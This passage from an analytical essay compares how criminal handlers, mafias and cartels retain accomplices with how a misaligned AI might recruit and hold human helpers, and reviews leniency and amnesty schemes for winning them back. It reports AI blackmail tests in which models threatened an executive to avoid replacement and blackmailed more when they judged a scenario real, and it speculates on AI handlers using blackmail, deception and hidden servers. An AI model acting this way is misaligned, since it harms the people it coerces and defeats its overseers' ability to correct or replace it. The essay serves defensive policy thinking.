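A handler who is willing to blow up his own recruits doesn't need their loyalty, because he needs each of them for only one task and can then find someone else. For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), journalists posed as a would-be saboteur and contacted a Telegram account that advertised to pro-Russian readers. The recruiter was brusque and made little effort to befriend or persuade their invented character. He raised the possibility of murder within a short conversation, without first assigning weeks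 of harmless errands. An Estonian security expert called this kind of recruitment "trash fishing", because few people respond but reaching them costs almost nothing.

An invented example shows how much such a handler would gain from loyal recruits. Suppose he wants 100 tasks done, and that of the people he approaches, one in 100 agrees to a first task and one in 50 reports him. After each task, a recruit takes on another with probability r, so each recruit does 1 / (1 − r) tasks on average.

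| Chance of taking another task (r) | Tasks per recruit | Recruits needed | People approached | Reports to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 50% | 2 | 50 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 80% | 5 | 20 | 2,000 | 40 |

If messages are free and nobody reports them, the handler has little reason to care whether recruits stay. Keeping them becomes worthwhile when approaching someone new is risky. A chatbot that reports such messages could therefore give handlers more reason to hold on to the recruits they have, by blackmail if necessary. It would still be worth having because it also prevents attacks, but the people already involved would need more help to leave.

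Handlers seem to keep good recruits for further jobs when they can, though they accept losing them. El Money worked with Lavrynovych for seven months, and The Moscow Times suggests that El Money wanted him to escape arrest because a compliant recruit was worth keeping. One of three men who blew up a Polish railway line in November 2025 reportedly had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in an earlier failed attack.

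A handler who can easily replace an accomplice has less reason to pursue him if he quits, but also no reason to pay him, protect him or keep him alive once the job is done. Telling the accomplice this may persuade him more than any argument about right and wrong, particularly if he joined for the money.

### Where the parallel with an AI fails

The handlers in these cases are people. Even the OCCRP's recruiter, whose account had "bot" in its name, was mostly a human typing replies. He had limited time for each recruit, which he used to discuss targets and prices. An AI could talk to one accomplice for hours every day while doing the same with thousands of others. These cases, in which attachment plays a small part, are therefore a poor guide to how much it would matter with an AI.

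The tasks differ too. Almost anyone can burn a car, and it takes one night. A man who leases servers or hides robots in a barn has to keep doing it for months, and the AI can't replace him without moving the equipment. Someone who works in a biological laboratory is even harder to replace. The saboteurs are more like the couriers and vandals an AI might hire than the accomplices it would most depend on and have most reason to keep from leaving.

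Threats may also work differently when they come from an AI. "I know where you live" is frightening from a man who might have Russian intelligence behind him. An AI without an organisation would have to hire somebody to carry out the threat, although its accomplice might not know that. The AI could still watch the accomplice as closely as a human handler can. Euromaidan Press reports that police in the Ukrainian city of Rivne are investigating a girl suspected of poisoning a soldier, and that her handler allegedly monitored her through her phone.

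Russia can gain something even when its recruits go to prison. El Money wanted the fires on the news and complained when no articles appeared. The Moscow Times points out that using Ukrainian refugees as arsonists can also turn their host countries against them, and a public trial doesn't prevent that. A misaligned AI still trying to stay hidden would get no such benefit. Investigators would get another phone full of its messages with every arrest, so it would have more reason than El Money did to stop its accomplices from leaving.

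## Leniency, amnesty and protection for people who leave

Lavrynovych stopped working for El Money when the police arrested him. Governments can also try to get accomplices to leave voluntarily by making it safer to do so. Leniency is a reduced penalty for an offender who comes forward or testifies. An amnesty is a legal promise not to prosecute a class of past offences. Both address an accomplice's fear of punishment but not their belief in the cause.

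### What an offer has to do

In the earlier comparison, an accomplice had an 80% chance of punishment if he left and a 20% chance if he stayed. Suppose a prosecutor cuts the penalty for people who leave from 100 to 20. The expected penalty is then 0.8 × 20 = 16 for leaving and still 0.2 × 100 = 20 for staying, so leaving is safer. Because the accomplice is four times as likely to be punished if he leaves, any penalty below a quarter of the full one is enough, and the prosecutor doesn't have to let him off completely.

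The margin is thin, though, and it is easy to lose.

| | Cost of leaving | Cost of staying | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 80 | 20 | Stay |
| Penalty for leavers cut to 20 | 16 | 20 | Leave |
| Same offer, but he is only 80% sure the prosecutor will honour it | 28.8 | 20 | Stay |
| Same offer, but he expects a reprisal as bad as 10 | 26 | 20 | Stay |
| Same offer, but also open to people the police have already caught | 16 | 4 | Stay |

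The third row shows the effect of credibility. If he thinks the probability that the prosecutor will keep the promise is c, his expected loss from leaving is 0.8 × (20c + 100(1 − c)), or 80 − 64c. That is below 20 only if c is above about 94%. With an offer of full immunity, he would need to be just over 75% sure, so a more generous promise can work even if he trusts it less, provided that its generosity doesn't make him suspicious.

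In the last row, he can wait until the police catch him and still get the reduced penalty, so his expected penalty for staying is only 0.2 × 20 = 4. That offer gives him another reason to stay. To get people to leave early, an offer has to become much worse once the police have found them.

The 80% figure also assumes that some people who leave never face punishment. If an accomplice has to confess to get the offer, he is certain to receive the reduced penalty. Leaving is then as bad for him as staying, at the full 20, so the prosecutor would have to offer a slightly lower penalty.

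### Italy's mafia witnesses

Since 1991, Italy has offered mafia members who cooperate with prosecutors shorter sentences and a protection programme that also covers their relatives. The legal term for these members is "collaborators of justice", but most Italians call them *pentiti*, or penitents.

Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2013), in *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime*, modelled the choice that a low-ranking mafia member faces once an investigation has begun. If he talks, the state takes a share r off his full sentence S, but he suffers harm L from the mafia's revenge. If he keeps quiet, he has a chance p of being convicted and serving all of S, and he also goes through the strain T of a trial, which some people dread more than others. He talks if (1 − r)S + L is less than pS + T.

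Suppose an accomplice faces a 20-year sentence, has a 40% chance of conviction, and doesn't mind the trial itself. If he keeps quiet, he can expect to serve 8 years on average. If he expects revenge as bad as 6 years in prison for talking, he will talk only for a sentence of less than 2 years. If good protection reduces the expected revenge to the equivalent of 2 years, he will accept a sentence of just under 6. So the better the state protects witnesses, the less leniency it has to give. If corrupt officials cut his chance of conviction to 20%, he can expect to serve only 4 years by keeping quiet, and even complete freedom would not make up for revenge as bad as 6 years in prison. Acconcia and colleagues conclude that the state may then have to pay witnesses as well as free them. Italy gives its collaborators an income and housing.

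Testimony from pentiti, mafia members who cooperate with the state, has clearly helped Italian prosecutors. In a trial that opened in 1969, before there were any pentiti, a court acquitted all 64 defendants from the Sicilian town of Corleone after a mafia war with more than 50 murders. In the "maxi trial" that ended in Palermo in 1987, Tommaso Buscetta and Salvatore Contorno supplied most of the crucial evidence, and the court convicted 360 of 474 defendants. A 1982 law that made mafia membership a crime also accounts for part of the difference.

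It is harder to tell whether the 1991 law reduced crime. Acconcia and colleagues look at murders because almost all of them come to light, unlike extortion. Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991 and fell to 119 by 2007. The pattern was similar in Naples, Reggio Calabria, Catania and Caserta, which have different mafias, so the end of one gang war can't explain it. Bank robberies and kidnappings unrelated to extortion rose during the 1990s, so not all crime was falling. Prosecutors also began opening about twice as many mafia cases as the police had reported to them, perhaps because collaborators told them about crimes the police had missed.

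But other things changed in Italy at about the same time. The mafia murdered the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino in 1992, and JURIST's *Former Italy mob boss known for ruthless killings released from prison* (2021) notes that tough new anti-mafia laws followed. Acconcia and colleagues accept that the state may have shifted resources to fighting the mafia in those years, or passed the leniency law because many mafiosi were already prepared to defect. The murder figures are consistent with a large effect of leniency, but they would probably look much the same if harsher policing had caused most of the change.

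They also found that in the ten judicial districts with the most mafia activity, fewer people became collaborators in years when courts acquitted more mafia defendants. A rise of 10 percentage points in the acquittal rate went with roughly one fewer new collaborator per district per year. This fits the model, because a man who expects to be acquitted has little to gain from a deal. The estimate comes from only eight years of data, and the link was not significant across all the districts in the study.

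Some mafia members turned down leniency and protection even when the alternative was severe. Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, two leaders of the Sicilian mafia, never cooperated, though they faced several life sentences. Bosses like them said they were protecting their status as men of honour. At the end of 2008 the protection programme included 833 former accomplices, but only about 100 had informed on the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, compared with 294 on the Camorra. The 'Ndrangheta recruits blood relatives, so a member who testifies may have to send his brothers to prison.

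Acconcia and colleagues also report that mafiosi rarely came forward before they were under investigation. A likely reason is that Italy's offer stays open after arrest, as the table above shows. This suits prosecutors, because arrested men make good witnesses against their bosses. But it means that the Italian scheme, though successful in court, is weak evidence that leniency can persuade people to leave while they are still free.

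### Protection from reprisal

Santino Di Matteo took part in the bombing that killed Falcone and began cooperating soon after his arrest. In revenge, the mafia kidnapped his 12-year-old son, Giuseppe. They held him for 779 days, then strangled him and dissolved his body in acid.

Such reprisals continued after the 1990s. On Christmas Day 2018, gunmen killed Marcello Bruzzese, the brother of an 'Ndrangheta informant, in Pesaro, shooting him 30 times. According to ANSA's *'Ndrangheta informant brother hit order* (2018), the protection scheme was supporting him financially, but his real name was on the intercom of his building. The interior minister said Bruzzese had asked to leave the programme. A case summary by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime describes the murder of Lea Garofalo, who had told the authorities about drug trafficking and a murder by her former partner, Carlo Cosco. She left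 witness protection in 2006. Three years later Cosco lured her to Milan by offering to discuss their daughter's university education, and he and his brothers killed her.

Neither Bruzzese nor Garofalo had full protection when they died. That may mean full protection works, but two cases are too few to show it. Nobody knows how many people stayed silent after reading about these cases.

Protecting witnesses takes a lot of effort. The Italian interior ministry's annual report, *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025), counts 707 collaborators with justice under protection at the end of 2024, along with 2,134 of their relatives, about three each. The state moves the families in most danger to other towns and gives them identity papers in false names while they are in the programme. When they leave, they can get a lump sum to start again. Permanent changes of identity are much rarer.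 The commission in charge approved only 17 in 2024 and has proposed making them easier to get, partly because public databases are now so closely linked.

The commission provisionally admitted 71 new collaborators that year and withdrew protection from 48 for breaking the rules. A collaborator also has to trust that officials will keep protecting him for years after he has told them everything he knows, and officials have to trust him not to tell an old friend where he lives. Italy's children's ombudsman, the Autorità garante per l'infanzia e l'adolescenza (2025), points out that when the state accepts a collaborator's help, it also takes on responsibility for his family's lives.

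### Making them race

Competition authorities have worked harder than mafia prosecutors to get people to come forward early. A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has promised immunity to the first firm, and only the first, to report its cartel before an investigation begins.

The race raises the expected punishment for staying. Suppose the accomplice thinks there is an even chance that his partner will go to the police first. If that happens, he is certain to get the full punishment of 100. If it doesn't, he still has his 20% chance of getting it. His expected punishment for staying is therefore 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, and he would be better off leaving for any penalty below 75, compared with 25 without the race. Acconcia and colleagues get a similar result when they add a second soldier to their model. Each soldier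 is more willing to talk because he fears that the other will, so the state can offer each of them less leniency. This doesn't hold when two witnesses together are much more convincing than one, because then the state wants both.

Leniency is difficult to evaluate because nobody knows how many cartels escape detection. A fall in discoveries could mean that there are fewer cartels or that the authorities have got worse at finding them. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore worked out how discoveries should change over time if leniency works. If a new leniency policy exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump as soon as it starts. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries should then drop below their old level. American cases over 20 years fitted both predictions.

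Other evidence is less encouraging. Steffen Brenner found no clear sign that the European Union's 1996 leniency programme made it harder to run a cartel. Leslie Marx and two colleagues estimated that 80–90% of leniency applications in the United States came after the Department of Justice had already started investigating. So even firms, which have lawyers to explain the advantages of confessing first, mostly wait until an investigation has begun.

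Experiments let researchers observe behaviour that real cartels would hide. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), participants played competing firms that could agree on prices and report each other. When reporting brought no leniency, fewer cartels formed than in a market without fines, but those that formed charged more. Participants used the fines to punish partners who undercut the agreed price. The fines therefore helped keep cartel members in line, much as compromising information does in a criminal group.

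Leniency for the first member to report deterred more cartels. It also made the surviving ones more stable, apparently because their members expected prices to collapse after a report. Prices fell to the competitive level only when the researchers paid people for reporting.

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) reports a later experiment in which high fines combined with leniency deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of discovering them by itself. Participants stayed out because they feared that a partner would betray them. Without leniency, participants again used low fines to punish partners who broke the agreement.

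The result suggests that the same evidence can keep accomplices together or drive them apart, depending on how the authorities treat the person who hands it in. But price-fixing in a laboratory differs greatly from arson, and participants risked only lower earnings. The effect would matter most for accomplices who know each other, as most of the saboteurs in the ICCT's dataset did, because someone who works alone for a handler has no partner who might report first.

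### An exit that the first task closes

Ukraine's treason law offers almost no leniency to people who come forward after they have started to act. Article 111 of the criminal code sets a penalty of 15 years in prison in peacetime and up to life under martial law. Its third part can exempt a citizen who accepted a criminal task from a foreign state. *Charges of treason*, by the law firm Pravovyi Lider, explains that the person must have done nothing to carry out the task and must have voluntarily told the authorities about it and the contact behind it.

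A stranger on Telegram might offer a 17-year-old $20 to photograph an electrical substation. If the boy reports the offer that evening, perhaps through the SSU's reporting chatbot, he goes free, but he no longer qualifies for that protection if he sends the photographs first and reports the stranger a day later. In the terms of the earlier comparison, sending them raises his penalty for leaving from 0 to 100. Taking a few pictures may hardly feel like a crime to him, but legally it may be the most important step he ever takes for the handler. Small first tasks let handlers find out who is willing, and under this rule they also take away the recruit's chance to leave without a penalty.

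Other rules soften this a little. Under the English text of the code published by WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, people who abandon an unfinished crime of their own free will are liable only if what they have already done is itself a crime. So a recruit who burns one lorry but gives up on burning a second can be punished only for the first. Ukrainian courts can also count surrender and sincere remorse in a defendant's favour. But a recruit can't know beforehand how many years that will take off his sentence, so it won't do much to change his mind.

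A good argument for the strict rule is that if the exemption covered completed attacks, a recruit could burn a lorry, collect his money, then report the handler and avoid punishment. One compromise would be a published scale of penalties that gave immunity to people who had only taken photographs or put up posters, and a fixed reduction to those who had damaged property but hurt nobody. The penalty for leaving would then rise with each task rather than all at once, so a recruit would always have a reason to stop.

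Ukraine has taken a similarly strict approach to people who work with the occupying authorities. *Survival or crime* (Syniuk, Deputat and colleagues, 2024) reports that the SSU had registered 9,179 criminal proceedings for collaboration by June 2024, and describes prosecution as the state's only response to such cooperation. Someone in an occupied town who took a minor post and regrets it has little reason to contact the Ukrainian authorities.

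### Amnesty after atrocities

Uganda went much further than Italy or Ukraine. In January 2000 its parliament passed an Amnesty Act for anyone who had taken part in armed rebellion since 1986. Religious and traditional leaders in the north, where the Lord's Resistance Army had abducted many children, had campaigned for it. A rebel had to report to an official such as a soldier, police officer, chief or priest, renounce the rebellion and hand over any weapons. He then got a certificate that protected him from prosecution, along with some cash and household goods. He didn't have to testify against anyone or describe what he had done.

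By 2012 more than 26,000 people had received amnesty, about half of them from the LRA, but not all of the recipients had left their groups because of the amnesty. Most abductees eventually escaped from the LRA, some recipients had come home before the Act, and others belonged to rebel groups that had made peace as a whole.

There is better evidence that hearing about a safe return makes a difference. Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes (2020) studied radio stations that broadcast appeals to LRA fighters to come home, often with messages from former fighters. Hills block radio signals for reasons unrelated to the war, so the researchers could compare similar places with better and worse reception. More exposure led to more defections and fewer deaths, so Kony apparently had good reason to ban radios. The researchers didn't separate the effect of the promised amnesty from the effect of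 hearing friends and relatives.

Thomas Kwoyelo's case shows how such a promise can fail. The LRA abducted him as a boy in 1987, and he became a commander. Soldiers captured him in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2009. He applied for amnesty in 2010, but prosecutors charged him with war crimes. In 2011 Uganda's Constitutional Court stopped his trial, ruling that the state had given amnesty to thousands of others and had no good reason to treat him differently. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2015, finding that the Act did not cover grave crimes against civilians. The High Court convicted him of 44 offences in August 2024 and sentenced him to 40 years that October, of which he had already spent about 15 in custody.

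Other LRA officers, including some more senior than Kwoyelo, had received amnesty and gone home. A commander still with the LRA in 2015 could have read the Supreme Court's decision as a warning. When Kwoyelo applied, the text of the Act did not exclude crimes such as killing civilians, so anyone who had committed them now had to wonder how a court would interpret his own amnesty certificate.

No Ugandan amnesty could cancel the arrest warrant that the International Criminal Court issued for Dominic Ongwen in 2005. The LRA had abducted him at about the age of nine, and he rose to command a brigade. He gave himself up in the Central African Republic in January 2015, reportedly after Kony had turned on him. In 2021 the court convicted him of 61 war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judges rejected his lawyers' argument that he had acted under duress,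 partly because many others had escaped and his power had given him chances to leave. They did treat his abduction as a reason for a shorter sentence.

The judges' reasoning is hard to dispute as law, but it is in tension with the offer. For ten years after the warrant, Ongwen could leave the LRA only by accepting a trial. He left when staying had also become dangerous. A promise from one authority is worth little to someone another can prosecute, so an accomplice whose crimes crossed borders would need a promise from each country that could charge him.

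People who have done terrible things may come forward without any promise of freedom. In March 1995, members of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon, released it on one of them, killing two station workers and injuring more than 200 people. While police were holding him over another matter, he confessed to the attack and told them who else had taken part. The court treated this as a voluntary surrender, for which Japanese law allows a lighter sentence, and in 1998 it sentenced him to life in prison. The other four men who released sarin were sentenced to death, including one whose train had no fatalities, and Japan executed all four in 2018.

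Leniency spared Hayashi the death penalty, but nobody had promised him anything. Japan had no formal plea bargaining then, and he could not have known that the prosecutors would ask for a life sentence. His case shows that a state can reward a confession to mass murder and still imprison the murderer. It is much less clear whether he confessed in the hope of a lighter sentence, because he also expressed deep remorse.

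### Whether former fighters stay out

An accomplice who accepts an offer to leave may go back later, when the money runs out or an old friend calls. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) tested one way to prevent this in an experiment with more than 1,000 men in Liberia. Most had fought in the country's civil wars, and many lived by illegal mining or rubber tapping. The researchers randomly chose which men to offer several months of farming training and counselling, followed by a package of tools and supplies.

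About 14 months after the programme ended, men who had joined it were earning a little more and spending roughly a fifth less of their time on illegal work, though few had given it up. They were also less likely to have had dealings with recruiters seeking experienced fighters for a war that had broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

A supplier had failed to deliver some of the packages, so some of the men were still waiting for a payment. These men cut back the most on illegal work and contact with recruiters. Someone who expects money next year has a reason not to go and fight in another country's war. If the same is true of accomplices, spreading support over several years would be better than giving it all on the day they leave. El Money used the same principle when he paid Lavrynovych in arrears.

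In Colombia, Oliver Kaplan and Enzo Nussio (2018) combined a survey of about 1,500 former guerrillas and paramilitaries with police records. Those who had weak family ties, had little education or lived near active criminal groups were more likely to return to crime. This study is closer to real life than a training scheme for farmers, but it can't separate causes as well. A man determined to give up crime may finish school and mend relations with his family for that reason.

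Neither study covers people who acted in secret. A former guerrilla's neighbours usually know what he was, but an accomplice who leased servers under a false name might be able to go home without anyone finding out. That could make it easier for him to start again, but also easier for the handler to find him and threaten to expose him.

### Objections to leniency

Giovanni Brusca, by his own account, set off the bomb that killed Falcone, Falcone's wife and three of their guards. He also confessed to about 150 murders, including the murder of Giuseppe Di Matteo, the boy killed because his father had talked to the authorities. After his arrest in 1996, Brusca became a collaborator himself. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *After Brusca goes free, the debate on the pentiti law reopens*, he served 25 years in prison and four on probation. The widow of one of the guards said this was not justice.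 DW quotes another widow as saying he cooperated only for the benefits, not from a change of heart.

She may well be right about his motives, but leniency is meant for that kind of person, since someone who is truly sorry might confess without it. Defenders of the law point out that Brusca's statements led to hundreds of arrests. Italy's deputy justice minister asked how many crimes would have gone unpunished if men like Brusca had kept quiet. Falcone's sister said she felt pain and bitterness at Brusca's release, but she defended the law, which her brother had wanted.

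The strength of this reply depends on whether the testimony prevents more murders or only adds detail to what the police already know. It doesn't remove the injustice, which people who have lost a relative are entitled to resent. The state can at least avoid granting more leniency than it needs to. Twenty-five years is a long sentence, and Hayashi may never leave prison. Uganda granted amnesty without requiring anything in return, not even the truth, so families there often never learned what had happened to their children.

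A second objection is that people will lie to get a deal. In 1985 an Italian court sentenced the television presenter Enzo Tortora to ten years for drug trafficking on the word of Camorra members who had turned state's evidence. He was innocent, and an appeal court acquitted him the next year. Vincenzo Scarantino falsely confessed to a part in Borsellino's murder, and several men he named spent years in prison until another collaborator, Gaspare Spatuzza, gave a different account that investigators could confirm. Brusca only pretended to cooperate at first. Cronache della Campania (2026) reported that Italy's highest court had annulled the conviction of De Micco, a Camorra boss. Prosecutors had relied on statements from several collaborators, which his lawyers called contradictory and unreliable.

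Italian law tries to prevent false testimony by collaborators. Judges may not convict on a collaborator's word alone, and since 2001 collaborators have had 180 days to tell prosecutors everything important they know, which makes it harder to invent new stories whenever they need a favour. These rules reduce the danger but don't remove it, because several liars can support each other, as they did against Tortora. Physical evidence and records that the witness could not have altered are a better check than a second witness who wants the same deal.

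Leniency may also make people more willing to join, because they expect to be forgiven. In Acconcia and colleagues' model, a recruit who knows he can trade testimony for a shorter sentence has less to fear, so the boss can hire him for less. Some leniency still reduces crime in the model, as long as the state doesn't offer too much. The first small sentence reduction persuades a few people who were already close to testifying, and it barely weakens deterrence.

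How much a leniency offer encourages people to join depends on when it expires. In the earlier example, a man thinking of joining expects a punishment of 20 without leniency if he stays in for good. If he could get the reduced penalty even after the police had caught him, that would fall to 4. If the offer ends when the police find him, the best he can do is leave early and take a punishment of 16, so the deterrent is only slightly weaker than with no leniency. The deadline therefore gives people a reason to come forward early and makes joining less tempting than it would be under an offer that stayed open.

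A government can reduce the temptation further by covering only crimes committed before it announces the offer, so that anyone who joins later gets nothing from it. But people will expect another amnesty if there has already been one. Uganda repeatedly extended its Act, let most of it lapse in 2012, and restored it a year later. That probably did little harm there, because abducted recruits hadn't chosen to join, so the prospect of a pardon couldn't have influenced them. With volunteers, each extension would make the next deadline harder to believe.

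## Could people who have committed crimes for an AI be won back?

No amnesty yet exists for people who broke the law for an AI, and hardly any such people exist. The nearest cases involve chatbots that allegedly encouraged a user's violence or sent him on errands. None involves an AI that was trying to gain power.

### What has happened so far

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who worked in the family's debt relief business. According to the complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), Jonathan began using Google's chatbot, Gemini, in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as help with writing. After he started using its voice version, Gemini allegedly called him its husband and claimed to be influencing real-world events. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini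 was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, adds that he allegedly came to believe Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport.

According to the complaint, on 29 September he went to a storage area near the airport, armed with knives. Gemini had allegedly told him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and to leave no witnesses. No truck came. Over the next few days he allegedly tried to carry out further assignments, which Gemini described as part of a larger campaign. He died by suicide on 2 October.

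No court has ruled on these allegations. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, Google said that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm. It also said that Gemini had made clear to Gavalas that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case in May. It argues that the claims are about the chatbot's output and not its design, which raises free speech questions under the First Amendment (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-July, when Google filed further arguments (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026). Even a ruling for the family wouldn't establish what happened, because at this stage the judge decides only whether the alleged facts,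 if true, would support a legal claim. In May 2025, AP reported that another federal judge had declined to accept a free speech defence at the same early stage, in a case against Character.AI over a teenager's death.

Even if every allegation is true, Gavalas is a poor example of an accomplice. He hurt nobody else, his family says he was suffering from delusions, and the complaint blames choices Google made to keep users engaged rather than any plan of Gemini's.

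Other cases involve encouragement more than direction. A widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has answered that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

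In an older case that did end in a conviction, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a Replika companion chatbot about his plan, and its replies were encouraging. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. But before he used the app, Chail had applied for military and police jobs that might have brought him near the royal family, so he seems to have already been committed when the chatbot encouraged him.

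### Blackmail in simulated companies

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published tests of whether AI models would blackmail someone. Sixteen models from several developers each played an assistant with access to an invented company's emails. In the main test, the model was told to serve American interests. It then read that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities. The table shows how often six of the models used blackmail in 100 runs of each version.

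| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

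These rates don't show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use, because the researchers had adjusted the scenario to make Claude models misbehave and had closed off honest alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. But when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

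The models in these tests are now several generations old. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reported almost no such behaviour in similar tests. It also reported that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested, which makes the result less reassuring.

The tests also differ from the blackmail that would keep an accomplice working. Kyle had committed no crime for the AI, and the AI was trying to stop one decision, not obtain months of help. In some runs the models didn't bargain. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote straight to Kyle's wife, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company, which left them with nothing to threaten him with. The tests show that models could find compromising information and use it without anyone suggesting it, but not that a model could keep an accomplice working that way.

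### What changes when the handler is an AI

An AI handler could have a record of every task, message and payment. How much this binds an accomplice depends on who else can read it. Gemini runs on Google's servers, and the Gavalas complaint quotes from conversations with it. An accomplice who took orders from a commercial chatbot would leave evidence that a court could order the company to hand over. He would face a considerable risk of punishment even if he stayed, so he would have less to lose by leaving. An AI running on hidden servers could keep the record from the police until they found the machines.

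The record might also help the accomplice. Lavrynovych could not show the London jury any threat from El Money, and hundreds of friendly messages counted against him. An accomplice whom an AI had threatened could show the threat to a jury if he had a copy of the messages that the AI could not alter.

The law applies to the person, not the AI. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, held that an AI agent is not the one "accessing" a computer under the federal hacking law. Mike Masnick writes on Techdirt's *negligence* page that a person is the one accessing it, and that the hard part is working out which person. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, suggests giving AI systems legal duties and incentives of their own, as the law does with corporations. If an AI had property that a court could seize, an accomplice could threaten the AI with a loss too. But the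 threat of a fine would do little to restrain an AI that expected to overthrow the government.

An AI's constant attention may matter more than any of this. An accomplice might leave when a handler's promises visibly fail, as Dorothy Martin's followers did. If the complaint is accurate, the missing truck was that kind of failure, but Gavalas attempted more assignments afterwards. When an accomplice starts to doubt, a human handler may be asleep or busy, while an AI can answer at once, before he has talked to anyone else. This is an inference from one disputed case, and delusions could explain why Gavalas continued just as well.

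An AI could also threaten a thousand accomplices on the same morning, each with details from his own file. Carrying out the threats would be harder, because police who received a thousand tips at once would realize that the accomplices had a common handler, and the accomplices it exposed would have no further reason to protect the AI. So mass blackmail would work best as long as no one defied it.

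The AI's weak point is that its accomplices have little reason to trust its promises. Mafia groups can become known for supporting the families of jailed members, because other members see whether the money arrives. An accomplice who knows no others can't check how the AI treated them. He can't be sure that the copy he is talking to will be the one that decides his fate, or that nobody will have retrained it by then. He also knows that the AI deceives people, because he has helped it do so.

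### People who did it for money

Nobody has studied a group of people who committed serious crimes for an AI, so the claims below about how they would respond are inferred from people who served human handlers. The same person may also belong to more than one group, since a man who did the first job for money may do the fifth because of a threat.

Paid accomplices should be the easiest to win back because, judging by the saboteurs hired online, few of them believe in the cause. Once the payments stop, they stay mostly out of fear of punishment and perhaps in the hope of collecting unpaid wages. A published scale of reduced penalties would ease the fear, and a reward, the measure that worked best against cartels in laboratory experiments, could replace the wages.

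If a state pays people to report an AI's crimes, someone could do a job for the AI, keep the fee, then report the job for a second payment. The state can avoid this by lowering the reward with each task the person has done. Suppose the AI pays €500 for a small first task, and the state pays €2,000 to anyone who reports the offer before doing the task but only €1,000, with immunity, to someone who reports afterwards. Doing the task and then reporting it earns €1,500 in total, so it is better to report at once. The AI could remove this advantage by raising its fee, and the state would then have to confiscate the fee.

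An offer like this won't reach people who don't suspect anything, such as someone who rents a flat for a stranger and never wonders who wants it. Winning back a courier may also not matter much, since the AI could hire another the same afternoon. It is worth far more effort to win back the man whose name is on the server lease.

### People whom the AI deceived

A woman who thinks she is copying files for the police doesn't want to leave, and nothing would stop her if she did. Once she learns the truth, she has a crime to hide and a strong motive to decide that it was harmless.

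Someone who unknowingly helped an AI commit a crime may be in a better legal position than they fear, because many offences require intent. A government could make this clear by promising not to charge people for what they did in good faith if they report it within, say, two weeks of finding out. That would give them a reason to act before they get used to their excuses.

But first somebody has to convince her that she has been fooled, and the AI could make that harder by warning her that impostors will soon tell her so. Gavalas allegedly believed that federal agents were after him, so a visit from real agents might have confirmed his fears. A sister or a family doctor would be a better messenger, and could perhaps offer to go with her to the police station to ask whether the officer she has been writing to exists.

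Proof may not be enough to win back people who half knew the truth. The security employees in the chief executive scenario could have asked why they had to grant access so discreetly for an investigation into spies. To accept the truth, people like them would have to admit that they had avoided asking. They would also need an explicit offer of leniency, because the good-faith promise would not clearly cover them.

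### People attached to the AI

Leniency does little to win back an accomplice who loves the AI. If his identity is fused with the AI's, he may see an offer of leniency for testifying against it as an invitation to betray a family member. His crimes can still keep him from leaving by cutting him off from people who might have taken the AI's place.

The most promising offer officials could make to an accomplice is a truthful assurance that helping them would not lead to the AI's deletion. Anthropic, for example, said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A dangerous model can be stopped without being deleted, because its weights can be stored offline.

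A promise to store the AI rather than delete it might completely fail to win an accomplice back. He couldn't talk to a stored model, and he may consider storage no better than death. The AI could also have told him that its developers always lie about this. And if the model is dangerous enough, a government may want to destroy every copy, so nobody could honestly make the promise. A false promise would be a mistake even if it worked, because the next accomplice would hear about it.

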